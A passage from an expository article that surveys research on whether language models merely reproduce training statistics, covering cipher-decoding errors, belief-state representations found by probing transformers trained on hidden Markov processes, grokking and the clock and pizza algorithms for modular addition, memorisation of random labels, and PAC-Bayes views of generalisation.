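These errors follow the statistics of the training text, but that doesn't show that the network works by matching stored frequencies. McCoy and colleagues, who ran the cipher experiments, say in a footnote that they don't claim models actually compute a prior and a likelihood. Bayes' rule describes the problem that a predictor faces, and any system that predicts English well but decodes the cipher imperfectly will lean towards likely sentences, as a person does when reading a smudged letter from a friend.

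The results for different shifts are harder to explain in other ways. A program that counted back through the alphabet would manage a shift of 2 if it could manage shifts of 1 and 3. When GPT-4 answered at once, it scored 2% on a shift of 2 and over 75% on shifts of 1 and 3, so it must have relied on something specific to each familiar shift, perhaps a memorised list of which letter stands for which. This supports the claim about the mechanism, for this model on this task. Even so, such a list would differ from a stock of remembered sentences, because its 26 letter pairs would work on messages that nobody has ever written before.

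Things look different when the model writes out its steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decode single seven-letter strings one letter at a time. They varied both the shift and the probability of the answer, from real words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". Different ways of solving the task would leave different traces:

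- If a model had only memorised familiar ciphers, its accuracy should be high at a shift of 13 and low elsewhere.
- If it leaned on the probability of the answer, it should do better on "mariner" than on "xcbrouw".
- If it really counted through the alphabet and sometimes slipped, its accuracy should fall as the number of places grew.

All three traces appeared. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was, and it jumped at a shift of 13. It also generally fell as the shift got larger, then rose again between 20 and 25. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one, so a shift of 25 is easy for anything that can count in either direction. The ciphers' frequencies don't explain the rise, because shifts in the twenties are all rare.

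GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic that decoding requires but didn't apply it reliably to letters. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with "a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning". The word "genuine" is open to argument, but the pattern of errors rules out two simpler accounts. A model that only looked up familiar cases would not do better on a shift of 25 than on one of 20, and one that always followed the rule would get everything right.

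If an error follows the statistics of the training text, those statistics had some influence on the output, but they may not have been the only influence. Checking for others requires a test like this one, where computing the answer and remembering it would lead to different mistakes.

### People make errors of this kind too

Defenders of language models also reply that human reasoning, too, depends on content that ought to be irrelevant. Psychologists have known this since the 1960s, when Peter Wason devised his selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or A alone.

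If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, the logic is the same, but most people see at once that they have to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. People also tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion, as in "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers".

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that language models, like people, reason more accurately about familiar content. If this dependence showed that models can't reason, it would also show that people can't, unless critics can identify a relevant difference between the two.

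People who can decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2. They may be slow and make mistakes, but once they understand the procedure they can apply it to any shift, with a pencil if necessary. GPT-4's failure on a shift of 2 has no obvious human counterpart, though any proofreader would recognize its habit of turning "owl" into "own".

A shared weakness doesn't show a shared cause either. People and models could both be biased towards believable conclusions for quite different reasons. The comparison could even support the statistical description, because much of human reasoning may also consist of well-practised responses to familiar situations. In that case, the description would fit people better than they suppose. Data on accuracy alone can't decide between these possibilities.

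## A process with hidden states, where good estimates require inference

Questions like this are hard to settle using English text, because nobody knows exactly what a perfect predictor of English would compute. So some researchers train small networks on artificial sequences whose rules they wrote. They can calculate the best possible probability for every token, and they know what a predictor has to keep track of to compute it. Even in very simple processes, the best estimate can depend on something that never appears in the data.

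### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov model is a process that is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a token and either moves to another state or stays in the same one, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. For example, someone in a windowless office could infer the weather (the hidden state) from whether colleagues arrive with umbrellas (the tokens).

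The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the rule for updating it when a token x arrives:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) × P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here b(i) is the current probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The sum covers every state i from which the process could emit x and move to j. P(x) is the total of these sums over all j, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule again, applied at every token, with each result used as the prior for the next token.

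The Zero-One-Random process emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. We can name its three states Zero, One and Random, after what each one emits. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the first token is 1. State Zero can't have emitted it. State One always emits 1, so it contributes 1/3 to the probability of seeing a 1, and the process then moves to Random. State Random emits 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/6, and the process then moves to Zero. The total is 1/2, and dividing each contribution by it gives a probability of 2/3 that the process is now in Random and 1/3 that it is in Zero.

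Suppose the second token is 0. Random emits 0 half the time and then moves to Zero, which contributes a probability of 1/3. Zero always emits 0 and then moves to One, which also contributes 1/3. After "10", the observer assigns equal probability to Zero and One.

After "01", the process must be in Random. If the 0 had been the random bit, another 0 would have followed it, so the 0 came from Zero and the 1 came from One.

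| Tokens seen | Zero | One | Random | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

All three belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. After "01", the token after next is certainly 0, because Zero always follows Random. After "10", the next two tokens are either 0 and 1 (if the process is in Zero) or 1 and a random bit (if it is in One), so the token after next is 0 only a quarter of the time.

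### Looking for belief states in a trained network

Shai and his co-authors trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, both labeled A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075. After a single A, an observer gives state A a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%. If the second token is B instead, the probabilities are 59% for state B, 36% for state A and 5% for state C. No n-gram table of fixed length gets these probabilities exactly right, because every earlier token affects them, if only slightly.

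Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A shifts every possible belief into a smaller triangle towards A's corner, and seeing a B or C does the same towards its own corner. Two tokens give nine smaller triangles, and three give 27. The beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller, slightly distorted copies of itself.

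The transformer was trained only on letters, with the usual cross-entropy loss on the next one, and never received any information about the states or the triangle. For every possible input, the researchers recorded the 64 numbers that the network holds at each position after its last layer, and calculated the correct belief state from the update rule. They then fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to predict the belief state from the 64 numbers. The plotted predictions formed the fractal.

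A regression with 64 inputs might produce a convincing picture by accident, so they ran several controls. They fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs, and it worked about as well on the other 80%. They also shuffled the belief states, so that each input was paired with another input's belief. The target was the same fractal, but now the regression put every input near the center of the triangle. Finally, they looked at the network at earlier points in training and found that the fractal had emerged gradually as the loss fell.

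The inputs held out from the regression were not new to the network. Its training used at least 64 million sequences of ten letters, and only 59,049 such sequences exist, so it must have seen the common ones many times. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on the claim about abilities, but it is relevant to the claim about the mechanism, since the network could have relied on a large table of memorised contexts.

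### A process where pairs of tokens are useless

Mess3 is limited as a test because its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe can't tell which of the two a network represents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation.

Shai and colleagues therefore also used the Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Any two tokens are statistically independent, so a bigram table does no better than chance, with a loss of 1 bit per token. A table that uses the last two tokens reduces the loss only to about 0.92 bits. A predictor that has identified where the groups of three begin can predict every third token with certainty, which lowers its average loss to 0.67 bits.

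To find where the groups begin, a predictor has to consider three possible alignments. Each alignment implies what every third token must be, and a single wrong token eliminates it. An ideal observer passes through 36 belief states in this process, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

The researchers measured how far apart the network's internal activity placed each pair of belief states. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. If the network had kept only the information needed to predict the next token, belief states with the same next-token probabilities would have been close together.

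The regression recovered the full belief state only when it used the activity of all the layers together. This makes sense because the last layer feeds directly into the prediction and can lose distinctions that don't affect the next token.

A transformer can achieve low loss without representing the belief states linearly. Shai and his co-authors mention one with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly, even though a linear regression can't read the belief states from it. Researchers have found empirically that training leads to a linear representation, but the theory of optimal prediction doesn't guarantee it.

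### Why training keeps what the next token doesn't need

Zero-One-Random shows why a predictor should keep distinctions that don't yet affect its next-token probabilities. Suppose another 0 arrives after "01" and after "10". The sequence "010" leaves the process in Zero, so the next token must be 0, while "100" leaves it in One, so the next token must be 1. A predictor that had treated "01" and "10" as the same would have to give 0 and 1 equal probabilities, which adds one bit of loss on a token it could have predicted with certainty.

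For a recurrent network, this reasoning amounts to a proof. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-length list of numbers, so it can't recover information it has dropped. To predict each next token as well as possible, it has to carry forward all the information from the past that helps predict any future token. A transformer can look back at the original tokens, so in principle it could wait to work out a distinction until it needs it.

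Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why transformers often compute such features early anyway. Later positions read the vectors that the network computed at earlier positions, so training to reduce the loss on a later token also adjusts how the network processes earlier ones. This effect is known as pre-caching. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at position nine, the network may compute it at position three as well. They call this circuit sharing.

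Experiments tested the importance of pre-caching by blocking it during training. In one task, a sequence begins with random tokens and continues with the tokens that most often came right after an "A" in the random part. A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks every token that follows an "A" and its second layer collects the marked tokens. The marks help only with later predictions, because the random tokens are unpredictable. Networks trained without pre-caching failed to learn the task.

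Small language models trained on children's stories also did much worse without pre-caching, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53. However, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about equally well with and without it. So the models learn much of simple grammar from predicting the immediate next word, and pre-caching must help with something else. It did influence other features, including how far into a story the model was.

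Rofin and his co-authors also examined Gemma 2, a language model from Google, and found that the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended to have relatively strong effects on the next token too. A feature such as "this text is in French" would help predict the next word and the fifty after it. So finding information about future words inside a language model doesn't show that the model computed that information in order to predict them later.

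### How attention builds a belief state

Finding belief states in a network doesn't explain how it calculates them. Bayes' rule calculates each belief from the one before, but a transformer layer processes all positions at once. Its attention step, which moves information between positions, gives each position a weighted sum of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with no negative weights.

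Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers deal with this on Mess3. Attention first computes an approximation that treats each token as separate evidence:

approximate belief = P(state) + Σ [P(state | one token) − P(state)]

The sum runs over all the tokens so far. A token further back contributes less, because the process may have changed state since then.

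One of their networks learned a noisier version of Mess3, which changes state 30% of the time and emits the letter of its state 60% of the time. Here a single A raises the probability of state A from 33.3% to 60%, a correction of 26.7 percentage points. The correction for an earlier A is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. After "AAA", adding the corrections gives 33.3 + 26.7 + 14.7 + 8.1, or about 83%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 79%. After a long run of As, the sum approaches 93% and the correct value approaches 82%. The sum is too high because it gives each A the correction it would get on its own, even though the second and third add less once the first has made state A likely.

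The rest of the layer is a small network that works on each position separately. It stretches and compresses the approximate beliefs until they closely match the correct ones. The theory also predicted how quickly attention should fade with distance, and the trained network's attention weights matched this prediction.

More surprisingly, the theory also predicted that one attention head isn't enough when Mess3 changes state more than two-thirds of the time. In that case, an A one step back is evidence against state A now, while an A two steps back is evidence for it. A head computes one such weighted sum, and its weights can't be negative, so it can't represent this alternation. Networks with one head did predict these sequences worse. Networks with a second head, whose vectors pointed in the opposite direction, learned the solution the theory predicted.

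A defender of the statistical description could fairly call the attention step a tally of letters that gives recent ones more weight. But the right weights depend on how quickly the hidden state changes, and the network then corrects the tally for overlapping evidence. Neither the tally nor the correction involves looking up how often a particular sequence occurred. The approximation fits the trained networks best when the letters are moderately informative about the state, and the fit worsens gradually outside that range.

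### The same predictions from different internals

This explanation relies on features specific to transformers, so other kinds of network might arrange the same information differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks on random walks across a grid. In the simplest version, a walker takes 20 steps up, down, left or right and must finish where it started. The networks see up to eight moves and predict the next one. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps left, so the order of the earlier moves doesn't matter.

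The transformers found the walker's position by averaging its moves. They represented left and right as opposite vectors, and likewise up and down, so opposing moves cancelled out and the average was the walker's position divided by the number of moves. This average and the elapsed time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the transformers' activity after attention, and later layers used both to compute probabilities for the next move. In a version with obstacles, three squares had identical probabilities for the next move but different probabilities for later moves, and the transformers represented the three squares differently.

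The study also included 60 recurrent networks, which reached essentially the same loss after training, except for some of the smallest on the obstacle version. A regression could recover position and time from these networks' activity too, but position and time accounted for only 48% to 79% of its variation, because the networks mixed them with other information and never isolated them at a separate stage.

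The two kinds of network had the same data, the same objective and nearly the same success, so none of these can explain the difference in how they organise what they have learned. The claim about the objective is true of both and doesn't specify that organisation. Neither kind was tested on situations unlike its training data, so this comparison doesn't show whether one arrangement would generalise better.

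### Does the network use what the regression finds?

The 2024 study's evidence from Mess3 and Random-Random-XOR comes from regression, which can find information that a network doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) checked for this by intervening on the original Mess3 network. An ordinary regression recovered the belief states almost perfectly, but changing the activity in the directions that the regression relied on barely affected the network's output.

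The problem is that an ordinary regression is fitted only for accuracy. If the activity hardly varies in some direction, but its tiny variations happen to track the belief state, the regression can give them a huge weight. In this case, more than 90% of the total squared weight was on a single direction with almost no variation.

They then used a regression that penalises large weights. It recovered the belief states less accurately, but changing the network's activity along the directions it found shifted the output mostly as the theory predicts. They chose the penalty size that worked best in the interventions, although the directions still came from the regression. The network thus uses something close to a belief state, but the triangle is visibly distorted when plotted from the directions the network uses, so the representation is less tidy than the crisp fractal suggested. Since this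 is Mess3, the researchers may instead have been changing a representation of the next-token probabilities.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds causal evidence from other small transformers, trained on systems of interacting agents. The researchers replaced the network's belief state with one from a different sequence and compared the new predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the replacement. They concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and hadn't just memorised the predictions.

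### From toy processes to natural text

The processes in the original experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Any collection of text can formally be described as the output of a hidden Markov model if the model is allowed infinitely many states. But nobody can list the hidden states behind ordinary English, so nobody can calculate the correct belief states to compare with a network's activity.

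The belief state for natural language would also have far more dimensions than a network's internal vectors, so any real language model would have to compress it. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) shows one way this can happen: when a process consists of independent parts, transformers learn to represent each part separately. Ten independent three-state processes have 59,049 joint states, so a single belief about all of them needs 59,048 numbers, but ten separate beliefs need only 20 in total. Language doesn't divide into independent parts, but the paper finds that transformers start by learning a factored representation even when the parts of a process depend on each other.

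Balcells and colleagues gave six open language models, including versions of Qwen and Llama, long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. The language models had not been trained on these processes and could learn about them only from the prompt. Regressions on the models' activity recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activity contained more information about the belief states than next-token probabilities could explain. Replacing one belief state with another shifted the models' predictions towards those that the new belief implied.

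Even so, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a model that uses only the last three to five tokens. Balcells and colleagues found that Qwen's internal activity often held better information than its output reflected. They couldn't establish whether the information beyond the next-token probabilities influences later predictions.

Results from strings of random-looking letters in a prompt may not carry over to prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that because the hidden Markov model determines the entire language in the original experiments, they show that transformers can track belief states but not that they do so for real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also treats it as an open question whether language models have similar representations of things like the role a word plays in a sentence.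 It warns that a triangle in a model's activity can be misleading, because several features that each respond to a different range of the same contextual variable can together form one even if the model isn't representing how likely different possibilities are.

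## Modular addition, where a network moves from a memorised table to an algorithm

The training data in the hidden Markov model experiments included most of the likely sequences, so those experiments provided little evidence about how networks handle new ones. The data was also random, so even a perfect predictor had some loss. Modular addition avoids both problems, because researchers can leave most of the questions out of training and every question has one right answer.

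Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. For a modulus p, you add two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and subtract p if the total is p or more. The whole task fits into a table with p² entries.

Suppose a network trains on 30% of the addition table for modulus 113, which is about 3,830 of the 12,769 pairs. Each of the other 8,940 or so entries could be any of 113 numbers, so the number of complete tables that fit the training data perfectly has more than 18,000 digits. Only one of those tables is the addition table, and counts from the training data can't identify it because the held-out pairs never appear there.

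### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. They compared the task to solving a Sudoku.

Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it did little better than chance on the held-out half until about step 100,000. It took almost a million steps to get nearly all of the held-out examples right. Its loss on those examples rose between about step 100 and step 100,000, so an engineer watching the run would normally have stopped it early and concluded that the network could only memorise.

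Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking. It depends heavily on the amount of data. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table for combining permutations of five objects, using one percentage point less of the table lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. The claim about the mechanism seems right about those networks, which had effectively just memorised their examples.

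Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network has learned when it generalises. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

### Numbers as angles

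The network places the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 360° × ka/p. A full turn returns to the same point, so adding the angles adds the numbers modulo p.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. Its first layer turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, and the later layers combine these using two identities from school trigonometry:

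cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

In addition modulo 5 at frequency 1, each step is 72°. To compute 3 + 4, 3 is placed at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The trigonometric identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the same direction as 216° + 288° = 504°.

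The network scores each candidate answer c by subtracting c's angle from the combined angle of the two inputs and taking the cosine of the difference. The cosine is largest when the difference is zero, which happens at the correct answer.

| Candidate c | Angle of c | Remaining angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 144° | −0.81 |
| 1 | 72° | 72° | 0.31 |
| 2 | 144° | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 216° | −72° | 0.31 |
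| 4 | 288° | −144° | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5.

One frequency is enough for modulus 5 but leaves only a small margin for modulus 113. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The right answer scores 1 at each of them, so with equal weights its total is 5. The number next to it totals about −2, because a step of one is a large turn at most of these frequencies.

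### Evidence from inside the network

The first clue was that the network's input weights were periodic. When Nanda and colleagues decomposed them into waves, only six frequencies had an appreciable size, and the later layers used five of them. Of the 512 units in the middle of the network, 433 each responded almost entirely to a single frequency. The weights that turn this activity into scores depended on ten directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of these five frequencies. The activity along these directions closely followed the cosine and sine of the summed angle.

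The periodic activity might still have been a by-product, so they tested whether the network used it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the activity instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. Unlike the ordinary regression on the Mess3 network, this analysis found directions that the network relied on.

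So the claim about the mechanism is false for this network. It doesn't look up pairs, and it couldn't get "57 + 80" right from stored frequencies, because that sum never occurred in training.

Every number appeared in training with dozens of partners, and the network can't handle a symbol it never trained on. A defender of the claim about abilities can therefore reply, with some justification, that the network is only interpolating. But interpolation requires some notion of which cases are near each other, and the symbols came with none. The network had to learn the circle before it could treat any pair as close to another.

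### What happens before the jump

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so only weights that keep reducing the loss stay large. Once a network fits its training data, the loss barely changes the weights, but weight decay keeps moving them toward solutions that need less total weight.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to follow this process. They repeatedly removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. A memorised table should be spread over all frequencies, so losing five should hardly matter, but the trigonometric algorithm can't work without them.

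During the first 1,400 passes the network memorised its training answers, and the final algorithm played no part. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the algorithm's contribution did more and more damage, because the network was gradually replacing memorisation with the algorithm. The ordinary training and test losses stayed flat during this period. Test performance jumped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay cleared away what was left of the memorised table.

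Grokking took much longer with weaker weight decay, and these networks didn't grok at all without any regularisation (weight decay or another technique that discourages complicated solutions). With enough training data, the delay disappeared. But the division run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, so other influences can evidently have the same effect. Power and colleagues found that noise in training also helps, and Nanda and colleagues mention a proposal that instabilities in training can act as a hidden regulariser.

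### Why the delay varies

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training data without generalising, and generalises only once they shrink to a suitable size. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tables. So the presence or absence of a delay doesn't show whether a network is learning an algorithm.

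*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) makes the idea quantitative. If weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights' size at each step, the time they take to shrink from one size to another grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. The delays in the paper's experiments on modular addition and multiplication followed this pattern. The theory also predicts no delay when the memorising and generalising solutions need weights of similar size. In the paper's test of this on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of 1s among a few chosen bits is odd or even, training and test accuracy rose together.

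According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), weight decay also acts as a threshold that determines whether the periodic structure forms. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) attributes the delay to two processes that run at different speeds, but its theorems cover only simplified networks whose units are linear or have a frozen on-off pattern. There is still no complete theory of full training, even for a one-layer transformer.

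### A second algorithm for the same sums

Networks with the same accuracy can use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the trigonometric method, which they call the clock. The other had fixed attention, so it simply added its two inputs together. It also placed numbers around circles, but used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

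The clock algorithm multiplies cosines and sines, and attention makes such products easy to compute. The pizza algorithm avoids multiplication by taking the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on.

In the modulo 5 example, 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint is at 252°. The pairs 1 + 1 and 0 + 2 also make 2, and their midpoints are both at 72°, which is exactly opposite 252° and so on the same line through the centre. The midpoint's distance from the centre is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.81 for 3 + 4 and 0.31 for 0 + 2. The closer a midpoint is to the centre, the harder it is to assign to a line, so a network that uses this method should be less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle, a weakness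 the clock algorithm doesn't have.

The fixed-attention network showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues limited its input to a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

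Changing the width of the network or the strength of its attention can abruptly switch it between the two algorithms. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and some use arrangements that aren't circles. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the rule used to adjust the weights also matters. It found the same periodic computation concentrated in a small part of one network and spread over nearly all of another.

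A network may also use a simple algorithm that looks complicated until the numbers are reordered. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo p found nearly every frequency in use and concluded that these networks used a messier method than those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they reduce multiplication to addition. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, adding the exponents gives their product as the fifth power, which is 5 (2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7). Once the researchers ordered the numbers by these exponents, only a few frequencies remained.

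These are tiny networks trained on a single operation, and how a commercial language model adds numbers is a separate question.

### Random labels and equal losses

Networks of practical size can also fit the data without learning the rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They then replaced all the labels with random ones, so a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

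One network with about 1.6 million weights learned the random labels perfectly, but it scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing among ten categories would give. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, and it scored 85.75% on new pictures. A larger network trained on ImageNet learned over 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

These networks could therefore have memorised the real labels too, and learned nothing useful for new pictures. Neither their size nor explicit regularisation explains why they didn't. The 85.75% came from a run without weight decay or altered copies of the pictures, and adding both raised it only to 89.05%. Weight decay therefore mattered much less here than in Nanda's networks, where it was decisive.

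Even a low loss on new data doesn't determine what a model has learned, as Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) show in *Position*. They trained a transformer on strings such as "aabb", which obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. They then gave the model beginnings such as "abaa", which break the second rule, and checked whether its completed strings still followed the first, as "abaabb" does.

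The string "abaa" has zero probability in the language, so how a model completes it cannot affect the loss, even with unlimited data. The cross-entropy decomposition in the first section determines a unique best prediction only for contexts that can occur. The trained model still balanced the letters in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 runs, compared with none before training. Two more models were also given examples of such strings, helpful for one and deliberately misleading for the other. Both reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

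Statisticians call a property non-identifiable if even unlimited data can't determine it. Reizinger and colleagues extend the idea to contexts that are possible but extremely rare. They prove that, for a certain kind of training text, if one model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, there is another that can't, even though its loss is arbitrarily close to the first model's. This is possible because long prompts made of such examples are so rare in the training text that getting them wrong barely raises the loss.

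If many solutions have the same loss, the loss can't explain why training arrived at one of them. The rest of the explanation is the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The network's design, size and starting weights can all contribute to this bias, as can weight decay and the procedure for adjusting the weights. An account of machine learning that mentions only the data and the probability estimates therefore leaves out part of the cause.

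### Fitting a model or teaching a skill

The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*. He grants that the mathematics and code of training match the textbook procedure for fitting a statistical model, but argues that the results look more like those of teaching a student mathematics.

Barak writes that in the standard picture, mixing data from different sources tends to make fitting harder, and extra data brings steadily smaller improvements. If n examples give 90% accuracy, getting to 95% typically takes about 3n more. Students, by contrast, benefit from varied exercises, can learn much the same thing from different textbooks, and sometimes can suddenly do something new when a concept "clicks". Barak finds these features in deep learning, where varied data helps and abilities sometimes appear abruptly as scale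 increases.

Barak's best evidence concerns two networks trained on images. One learned from labelled images, and the other learned without labels, on tasks such as filling in a missing part of a picture. Barak and his collaborators joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other, and the hybrid worked nearly as well as the originals. Different objectives had produced similar internal representations, which would be odd if each network had only fitted its own target.

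Modular addition partly supports the comparison between a network and a student. Grokking looks like a concept clicking, and the network does learn a procedure that works on new sums. But the change looks sudden only when measured by accuracy, since the algorithm had been forming for thousands of passes through the data. The clock and pizza networks also learned different methods from the same data, which fits poorly with the idea that the details of training hardly affect what a network learns. The comparison also gives no way to calculate how much training is enough.

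### The reply from statistical theory

Barak says he is contrasting deep learning with classical textbook statistics. Wilson (2025) replies to such arguments in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, saying that the textbooks neglected ideas statisticians developed decades ago. The older approach controls error by restricting the set of functions a learner can choose from. Wilson recommends allowing a huge set and adding what he calls a soft inductive bias, a preference for simple solutions that doesn't rule out complex ones.

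Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with 150 powers of x and a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because that has the smallest penalty. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial can still pass through every point. Zhang and colleagues were puzzled by the same behaviour in neural networks. Wilson also reproduced their experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that isn't a neural network.

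The theory behind this is a bound on the error. Fix, before seeing the data, a prior probability P(h) for every possible solution h. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, every solution satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. The size of the whole set of solutions doesn't appear. What matters is how probable the chosen solution was beforehand. A common choice of prior halves the probability for each additional bit needed to write the solution down.

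For modular addition with modulus 113, a memorised table has to record about 3,830 answers at 6.8 bits each, or about 26,000 bits. With δ at 5%, the square root in the bound is then 1.54, which makes the bound useless because no error rate can exceed 1. If the rule for addition takes 500 bits, the square root is 0.21, so a solution that fits all the training pairs must be right on at least 79% of the whole table. To apply the bound to a trained network, one compresses its weights and measures the file size. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights.

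PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds extend the method from one solution to a distribution of good ones. They replace the term for the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the prior. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) explains that all these bounds capture the same intuition, that a learner generalises well if its bias matches the data.

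Wilson doesn't make grokking a main topic, but he notes that it isn't specific to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. That weakens any argument that grokking sets deep learning apart from statistics.

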